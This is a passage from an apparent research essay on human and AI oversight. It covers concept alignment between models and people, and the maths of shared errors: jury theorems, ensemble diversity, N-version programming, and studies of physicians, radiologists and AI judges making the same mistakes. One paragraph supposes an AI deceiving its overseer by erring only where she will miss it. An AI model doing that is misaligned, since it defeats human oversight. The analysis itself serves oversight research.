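Training on human data also makes a match between a model's concepts and people's harder to interpret. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may copy their concepts instead of discovering them in the world. A vision model trained to predict English captions may do the same. AlphaZero is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it acquired some human chess concepts without seeing a human game. For an overseer, a copied concept may be as useful as a discovered one, as long as the model keeps using it.

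In the largest comparison of object concepts, Du and colleagues (2024) had models make 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects, then reduced the judgements to 66 underlying dimensions (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*). The corresponding human database, THINGS, has 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people (*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, 2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that the models' dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models that take both images and text matched people's choices better than text-only models.

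However, people and AI systems can make similar choices for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2024) compared the dimensions underlying similarity judgements in people and vision networks. Many of the networks' dimensions looked interpretable and close to human ones, but people relied mostly on meaning, such as what kind of thing an object is, while the networks relied mostly on appearance. On closer comparison, the networks' dimensions also tracked their apparent properties less consistently than human dimensions did. An overseer who labelled a network's dimension "animal" might find that it also responded to something that merely looked like fur.

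The evidence from words is more mixed. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human ratings of about 4,442 words, including the Glasgow Norms, a set of ratings by 829 people. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on qualities such as emotion but less well on sensory and motor experience. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with additional training on images.

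Models can still learn a surprising amount about the senses from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were in six sensory datasets. The models' ratings correlated with people's in every dataset and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch. This is compatible with the weakness on sensory words, because a model can capture the order of colours and still rate other sensory experiences poorly.

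Newer language models have concepts closer to people's than older models did. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated pairs of items, and the resulting structure closely but not perfectly matched the human one. Several much smaller recent models also did better than GPT-3.5. But the models had difficulty reproducing the variation between individual people.

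All these results depend on the model using the same concepts in its work as in the test. A 2023 study of earlier models, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gives reason to doubt this. According to *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), the study found that people's conceptual structure was consistent across cultures, while that of language models varied with the task.

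### Where concepts are likely to differ

Models differ partly because they have different information. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't reach the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different facts. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. But missing information does not account for the whole gap between vision and language models. When Koepke and colleagues gave language models longer descriptions of photographs, agreement with vision models stopped improving once the descriptions reached about 100 to 250 words. Each kind of model organised the fine detail consistently, but the two kinds did so differently.

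Training goals also affect how closely a network's concepts match people's. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared vision networks with the same design, training pictures and starting values. Some learned to assign category labels, while others learned to match a language model's representations. Those trained to match the language model fitted people's similarity judgements of natural scenes better. Category labels may leave out relations that people notice. A network can learn to label kitchens, dining rooms and beaches correctly without representing kitchens as more similar to dining rooms than to beaches.

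People and machines also form different concepts because their capacities differ. A person can hold only a few things in mind, so her concepts have to leave out a lot, and what she can leave out depends on her goals. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that someone who already knows the ideal gas law could still predict a little better by checking for air currents in the box. A person might reasonably ignore the currents, but training rewards a network with spare capacity for tracking them, along with many other weak clues that nobody has named. Texture 41 could be such a clue.

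In some fields, AI systems may form concepts that people don't have. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and suggest that a system for predicting protein structures may find shortcuts that are useful nowhere else. The commenter who mentioned air currents also said that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggested that people may now lack concepts that a very capable AI would find as natural as we find zero.

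The level of detail therefore matters as much as the field. A program and a radiologist may agree on what counts as a mass but not on which masses resemble one another, and her decision to recall a patient may depend on the finer comparison. However, Koepke and colleagues found no clear drop in agreement between vision and language models on finer distinctions, relative to the agreement between vision models. When they reduced each class of photographs to its average, vision and language models agreed at 0.79, about 84% of the lowest agreement between two vision models. For photographs within a class, agreement was 77–85% of that between vision models.

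### How much choice developers have

When a few facts determine everything that matters about something, as a gear's angle does, a capable program will tend to encode those facts whatever its developers intend, and its overseer is likely to have a concept for them. Developers have more choice over finer distinctions, which depend on the training data and the goal. Making a model larger may improve its predictions without making its distinctions more like people's.

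When the checker is another AI, it may be hard to find one whose concepts differ from those of the system it checks. Two models from different companies can share broad categories, and two language models can share finer ones as well, so replacing one with the other may add little variety. A vision model and a language model are likely to differ more. Some useful concepts, including some of AlphaZero's, have no human counterpart, and developers can share them only by teaching them to the overseer. Otherwise, developers must either accept that she can't follow the steps that use those concepts or build a system that works without them.

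## Why is a check worth more when the checker errs differently?

An overseer may struggle to follow an AI system whose concepts differ from hers, but she may also make different mistakes from the system. The value of this difference depends on how the two combine their judgements, for example by voting, averaging their answers, or letting one veto the other.

### Majority votes

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved the jury theorem, a result about voting. It applies to a group answering a yes-or-no question when each member is competent, meaning right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more or less likely. If all members are equally competent, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

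If radiologists each misjudge 100 scans in every 1,000 and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three misjudges 28 scans, a majority vote of five about 9, and a majority vote of seven about 3. These figures come from multiplying probabilities, such as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, for the chance that two particular radiologists are both wrong, which is valid only when errors are independent. If all the radiologists judge by ragged edges and miss the same smooth tumours, a majority vote of seven will still misjudge 100 scans.

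*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes how such theorems support arguments for democracy as well as for juries. But *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that whether each premise is justified depends on what one means by probability, and that no meaning justifies both at once.

An invented example shows how the premises can conflict. Jurors are always right on 30% of questions, but the other 70% contain a misleading clue, and on those each juror is right only 40% of the time. Each juror is therefore right 58% of the time overall, which counts as competent. Three jurors deciding separately will produce a correct majority only 55% of the time, and a very large jury only 30% of the time. The jurors' errors are independent on any one question, but on most questions each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.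 They are competent only on average over all questions, and over all questions their errors are not independent, because one juror's error is a sign that the question is misleading.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem from premises they consider defensible. In their version, large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

### How many judges a panel amounts to

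If judges give numbers instead of votes, there is a simple measure of how much correlation costs. Suppose that n judges' errors have the same variance and that every pair of judges has error correlation r. The variance of their average error is the variance for one judge multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent judges, it would be the variance for one judge divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

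n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but as only one if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' language models on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise the count above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Some of this correlation would appear between any forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, nearly all of them are wrong in the same direction.

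The effective number doesn't account for a constant bias. Spiro's three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their estimates can't remove an error they all make in the same direction.

### Averages and disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), used an exact identity for the benefit of averaging. An ensemble is a set of fallible judges or models whose answers someone combines. If the combined answer is the average, then:

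squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the individual guesses and their mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess it:

| Guesses | Their average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 114 | 102 | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| 110 and 114 | 112 | 148 | 4 | 144 |

The individual guesses are equally good in both rows. In the first row, one guess is too high and the other too low, so their errors nearly cancel, while in the second both are too high. The identity follows from writing each error as the difference between the guess and the average guess, plus the difference between that average and the truth. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish because the guesses' differences from their average add up to zero.

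Anyone can calculate the spread without knowing the truth. Since a squared error can't be negative, the average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. A large spread therefore proves that the guesses are, on average, far off, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close to the truth, as the guesses of 110 and 114 show. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples for five small networks learning a simple function. At each step they considered 800 random inputs and supplied the correct answer for the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

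Krogh and Vedelsby say that more disagreement helps as long as the individual errors do not grow. Replacing the guess of 90 with a less accurate guess of 40 would increase the spread, but the average would fall to 77 and its squared error would rise to 529.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the result to many other measures of error, each with its own way of combining answers. A model's expected error includes bias, which is how far off its typical prediction is, and variance, which is how much its predictions change with the training data. The ensemble's expected error is the models' average bias plus their average variance, minus diversity, which measures how much they disagree. Changing the models to increase diversity usually changes bias or variance too, so Wood and colleagues treat diversity as a trade-off to manage and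 advise against simply maximising it.

When answers are either right or wrong, the same amount of disagreement can help or harm a majority vote, depending on which answer is correct. If three voters split two to one, the majority outvotes an error when the two are right, but outvotes the correct answer when they are wrong.

A forecasting experiment shows what diversity can add among models of similar quality. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 113 questions about future events. They then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. Their score gives 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The best team had two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but the best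 team without it scored about 1.7 points lower. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. They did not calculate confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps.

### A veto and the errors that pass it

An overseer usually accepts the AI's answer or objects to it, rather than averaging it with her own. If she judges the case herself first, she will object to an error unless she makes the same one. The value of her check therefore depends on the shared-error rate, the fraction of cases that both get wrong in the same way.

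Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how this rate depends on accuracy and correlation when two models judge the same claims. The derivation takes three steps and applies equally to a person and an AI answering yes-or-no questions:

1. Let X be 1 when the AI is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let Y be the same for the overseer. The averages of X and Y are their error rates, p₁ and p₂. The average of X × Y is the shared-error rate, because the product is 1 only when both are wrong.
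2. The covariance of X and Y is the shared-error rate minus p₁p₂.
3. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging gives:

shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the AI and the overseer are each wrong on 10% of cases, the AI makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases, and the correlation determines how many of them the overseer can catch:

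| Error correlation | Shared errors per 1,000 cases | AI errors the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 of 100 |
| 1 | 100 | none |

The shared-error rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, since a shared error is an error by both. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would produce 5 shared errors per 1,000 cases, and complete overlap 50. The correlation at complete overlap is only about 0.69, because the less accurate party also makes errors that the other doesn't. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the worst possible for this pair, but it would be far from the worst if both rates were 10%.

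Under the formula, a checker's accuracy can matter as much as how differently it errs. If the AI and its overseer each err 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, they share 37 errors per 1,000 cases. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers that to 28, while halving the overseer's error rate instead lowers it to about 25. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced error correlation by at most about 0.1, and reduced shared errors by about one percentage point or not at all. A checker chosen because it errs differently may even share more errors with the AI than a similar checker would, if it is much less accurate.

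### Programs that failed together

A correlation measures how much errors overlap but doesn't explain why. Software engineers looked for an explanation when they tried to make programs safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the engineers use the majority output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but was expensive, and people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

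Supporters of multi-version programming assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

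The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 127 cases. The difference is 100 standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

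A shared background did not explain the common faults either, since they appeared at both universities. One of these faults was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle that two of the points make at the third is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot about 180°, so in effect these students had the same incomplete concept of a straight line. The fault made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. If the programs had failed independently, even one such coincidence would have been unlikely.

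About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder, or that compilers and tests had caught more of the unusual faults, leaving those caused by common misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

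Using several versions still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three programs, majority voting was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups, however, were much less reliable than some single programs. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, so these numbers may not carry over to large commercial systems.

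### Why independent work produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. As Littlewood and colleagues describe it, their model starts by defining the difficulty of a case, θ, as the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that teams might have written will fail on that case.

Suppose two teams work entirely separately. On a case of difficulty θ, both programs fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all cases gives:

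shared failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, so the programs will fail together more often than that. If one program fails, the case is probably hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate for independent failures.

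Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to allow for teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. A case may then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B:

shared failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the cases that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is possible in principle, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real project.

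The same model can describe a radiologist and an AI. Suppose that each has a hard tenth of cases, on which it errs 52% of the time, and that each errs on 2% of the rest. Each then misjudges 70 of 1,000 scans. Assume also that on any given scan, one party's error makes the other's no more likely. The number of shared errors depends on how far the hard tenths overlap:

| Overlap of the hard tenths | Shared errors per 1,000 scans |
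|---|---|
| Complete | 27.4 |
| Half | 14.9 |
| What chance would produce | 4.9 |
| None | 2.4 |

With complete overlap, the 100 hard scans contribute 100 × 0.52 × 0.52 = 27.04 shared errors, and the 900 easy ones contribute 900 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.36. With no overlap, 200 scans are hard for one party and easy for the other, and contribute 200 × 0.52 × 0.02 = 2.08 shared errors. The remaining 800 contribute 0.32.

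Concepts can affect which cases are hard. If a radiologist and a program both judge by ragged edges, smooth tumours will be hard for both, even if the program was developed independently of her. For a program that relies on texture 41, the hard cases will be tumours that lack this texture, and many of those may have ragged edges that she can see.

Different concepts can't remove all the overlap in errors, because some tumours barely show on the mammogram. The assumption about individual scans may also fail if the program learned from the radiologist's own diagnoses, because it might copy her particular mistakes. The number of shared errors could then rise above 27.4, up to a limit of 70.

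Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to mammography. Their program marks suspicious features, and a radiologist examines those and any she has found herself. The pair can fail to recall a patient with cancer because both overlook the tumour, or because the radiologist examines it and decides that it is harmless. Strigini and colleagues note that a program could be very useful against the first kind of failure if it found the cancers that radiologists find hardest, even if it were much worse at finding most others. A program that only marks features does not correct the second kind, however much its concepts differ from the radiologist's.

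### Someone still has to settle the disagreement

In the models of joint failure, a case is a success whenever at least one party is right. This suits a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, either of which can shut it down. Some other systems also have a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that turned the signals red if two programs gave different results, so the trains stopped without anyone having to know which program was right.

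In most oversight, someone has to decide. In the example above, the radiologist and the AI disagree on about 85 scans per 1,000 if they have the same hard tenth, and on about 135 if their hard tenths don't overlap. Suppose a second radiologist settles each disagreement:

| How often she picks the right answer | Final errors, same hard tenth | Final errors, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 70 |
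| 90% | 36 | 16 |
| 100% | 27 | 2 |

If she does no better than a coin toss, the check doesn't change the number of errors, since each party alone would have made 70. Different errors give her more chances to correct a mistake, but they help only if she can tell who is right. That may be harder when the AI's reasoning uses concepts she doesn't know.

The hospital could avoid the decision by recalling every patient whom the AI or the radiologist flags, but then it would have more false alarms when the two wrongly flag different patients. If each wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 healthy patients, the hospital recalls 50 of them when the two flag the same patients and 100 when they flag different ones. Under this rule, the hospital would want the AI and the radiologist to miss different cancers but raise the same false alarms.

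### Averages, rare events and chosen errors

The difficulty models give averages over the programs that teams might have written, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. An organisation therefore has to measure the shared errors of its own AI and overseer. This takes many cases with known answers, because shared errors are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same arithmetic, a hospital would need about 4,600 scans with known diagnoses, and no shared error among them, to be 99% confident that a radiologist and an AI make a shared error on no more than one scan in 1,000.

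Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some errors that AI models share without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, and on 4 more both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The test detects the 6 but misses the 4, because they look the same as agreement on the truth, so models that share a consistent misconception would pass every time.

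Any measurement also assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the sample. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a program's reliability in one setting may not carry over to another. A radiologist and an AI that struggle with different tenths of the cases could start to share many errors if a new scanner produced images that were hard for both.

The assumption is least safe when something selects for errors that the checker will miss. An attacker might look for images that both the AI and the radiologist misread, or an AI trying to deceive her might err only where she was unlikely to notice. In the example above, if all 70 of the AI's errors fell in the radiologist's hard tenth, she would miss about 36 of them, compared with 27 when the hard tenths merely coincide. If the AI could predict which scans she would misjudge, she could miss all 70, even if the two had made almost no shared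 errors in earlier tests.

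## How often do people and AI systems make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how often people and AI models fail on the same cases in law, medicine and reasoning puzzles. They have to account for each side's accuracy first, because an accurate person and an accurate model agree on most cases even if their errors are unrelated.

### Allowing for accuracy

Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right on 90% of scans and err independently. Both are right on 81% of scans and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each were right on only 60% of scans, their results would match on 52%. An 82% match is therefore expected by chance for the first pair, but for the second it would suggest that their errors overlap heavily.

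Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, write it as:

error consistency = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

A match is a case on which both judges are right or both are wrong. A score of 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same cases.

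| Accuracy of each judge | Match expected by chance | Observed match | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 90% | 82% | 87.4% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 52% | 82% | 0.63 |

The pair in the middle row shares 37 errors per 1,000 scans, the same number that an error correlation of 0.3 produces at this accuracy. The two measures are equal whenever both judges are equally accurate.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even if the answers differ. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, a program diagnoses asthma and the patient has heart failure, both are wrong, but their disagreement would prompt a second look. Goel and colleagues therefore designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which has the same form but compares the answers themselves. For multiple-choice questions, its two ingredients are:

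observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p₁ × p₂ over the options

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The last term assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any wrong option.

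Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, assign 100% probability to each answer they choose, and are both wrong on 37 questions per 1,000. Error consistency is 0.30 whether or not their wrong answers match, but CAPA is 0.33 if they choose the same wrong option on all 37 questions and 0.13 if they never do.

### People and models on the same cases

Studies that compare people with models mostly report plain correlations, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Several of them find that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu and colleagues took pairs of classifiers, human or model, and looked only at images that both had misclassified. They scored how often the two gave the same wrong answer beyond chance. Two people or two models tended to score higher than a person and a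 model.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models could tell real photographs from AI-generated imitations. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators produce 1,200 imitations. The 136 members of the public, who each judged 20 images, were right 64.8% of the time. The four AI models, which judged every image, never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes.

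Accuracy on individual images correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Adding more models therefore did little to catch the fakes that others missed.

People and models could correct some of each other's mistakes. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. The majority of people was therefore wrong on about 26% of images, and the majority of models on 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 8.7% of images. They were wrong together about 1.7 times as often as that, even though the correlation was low.

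Different concepts may explain some of the gap between people and models. One fake image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models judged it real with high confidence. GPT-5.1 cited natural-looking textures and lighting. Roughly one in five human explanations drew on everyday experience, but almost no model explanations did.

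Other explanations are just as plausible. All four models tended not to call images fake, so they would all miss convincing fakes whatever concepts they used. Each image also received only two or three human judgements on average, so one person's lapse of attention could make the crowd's answers differ from the models'.

### Diagnosis

The largest comparison of physicians and language models on the same cases is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It used 2,133 written case descriptions for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed its five most likely diagnoses for every case.

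The correct diagnosis was missing from 34–54% of the AI's lists, depending on the model. A physician named it in 30–38% of those cases, usually in first place. Physicians could therefore correct a useful share of the model's errors, but they missed the diagnosis more often in these cases (62–70%) than across all cases (49%). These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3, close to the one for photographs.

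When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did when both were wrong. This matters for oversight because a physician who had written down her own diagnosis would notice that the model's was different, even though hers was also wrong. In a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a photograph is real, two wrong answers are always the same, so the overseer would see no disagreement.

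*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician response was also wrong. The cases may have been hard, or the reference diagnoses may have been doubtful. If a reference diagnosis was wrong, correct answers would have been counted as shared errors.

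*The PERFORM Study* reports a higher figure. It compared trainee doctors with language models on scenarios in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the error patterns of the three best models correlated with the trainees' at 0.67. The correlation may be lower for individuals, who do the checking in practice, because averaging across a group removes individual lapses.

A much lower correlation can still matter when errors are rare. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example in which a clinician errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases, a model errs on 7.5%, and both err on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on only 0.71%. The error correlation is only about 0.1, but it doubles the number of cases that both get wrong. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own cases, with clinicians working unaided.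 The evidence so far comes mostly from written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor sees.

### Similar errors on different problems

People and models can make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios to complete. In one, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer. People were right 71% of the time. A second group got another try at the questions they had missed and tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness was not the main cause.

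A model can do badly on the same types of question as people without failing on the same individual questions. The model that best matched people was a small one from Google's Gemma series. Its performance correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89 across 22 types of question. The match was looser for individual questions, with a correlation of 0.40 in a further set of scenarios that differed by only a word or two. In that set, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% realised that stew would.

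The strongest models avoided common human mistakes, so they resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of questions and GPT-5.2 on 87%. If a typical participant checked either model's answers, most disagreements would come from the participant's mistakes, however few mistakes the two shared.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) separates the kind of error from the problem on which it occurs. The researchers used puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a slightly altered version of the correct rule that would produce exactly that answer. They found one for about half of the human errors and at least half of the machine errors.

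People and models both tended to adopt rules that were too simple, some of which fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to tie the rule to the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one. But people and models often failed on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with those of each model set-up at 0.30 to 0.34, while the set-ups correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four set-ups were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which probably raised the correlations between set-ups.

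This combination could help an overseer, who might recognise a familiar kind of mistake in a model's reasoning on a puzzle she would have solved correctly. The study did not test whether people can do this.

### Similarity and skill

How closely a person's judgements match an AI system's can also depend on the person's skill at the task. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of algorithms. The research covered six algorithms and nearly 4,000 people who took a standard face-recognition test, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest.

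Accuracy alone would produce some of this agreement, since two judges who are usually right will usually agree. The finding is also about which faces look alike, so it does not show that skilled reviewers accept the same false matches as the algorithm. It does, however, complicate the choice of a reviewer, because a police force's best face recogniser would probably also be the person whose judgements of faces are most like the algorithm's. A weaker recogniser would disagree with the algorithm more often, but many of those disagreements would come from her own mistakes.

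### When the checker is another AI

Researchers can compare many more AI checkers than human ones, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

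Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models should be expected to agree on errors more often than if they picked at random. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Two models agreed on more of their errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both accurate. The link with accuracy remained after the team controlled for the other two factors, so two strong models from different companies may still be poor at catching each other's errors.

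Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The models date from early 2025 or before.

Such similarity biases the AI judges that developers use to grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

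The judges' scores for a model correlated with their CAPA similarity to it, at an average of 0.84 across all judges. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, since a good judge is more similar to a good model and should score it higher. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged model's accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Using a judge from another company does not remove this bias toward similar models if the two models make similar mistakes.

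Kim and colleagues describe how the bias arises when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge marks a model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is different. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Underrating stronger models limits how far a weaker checker can oversee them.

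A panel of judges helps less than you would expect from its size. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

Differences between models can also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from the labels. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and finished 7.4 percentage points higher, 3.3 points above their teachers. They gained more on tasks where their errors had been less like the teacher's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy).

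To see where the gains came from, the team also trained the larger models on correct answers. In cases that these versions got wrong but the small teacher got right, the larger models trained by the teacher were right 42% of the time. They had apparently learned something from the teacher that they did not learn from correct answers alone. An overseer whose corrections become training data might have a similar effect, but these experiments involved only models.

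### Does choosing a different AI checker help?

If similar models share errors, a developer might look for a checker from another model family, or read a checker's activations instead of its answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested both ideas with 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five collections, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a collection. The researchers counted a false claim as a shared error if both models accepted it.

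The team measured each model's judgement in two ways. They asked the model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They also trained a probe on labelled claims to predict from the model's activations whether a claim was true. To compare the two methods fairly, the team adjusted the text answers to accept as many claims as the probes did.

The table applies the shared-error formula to the results. All figures are percentages of the false claims, and the lower two rows use probes.

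| Comparison | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Shared errors |
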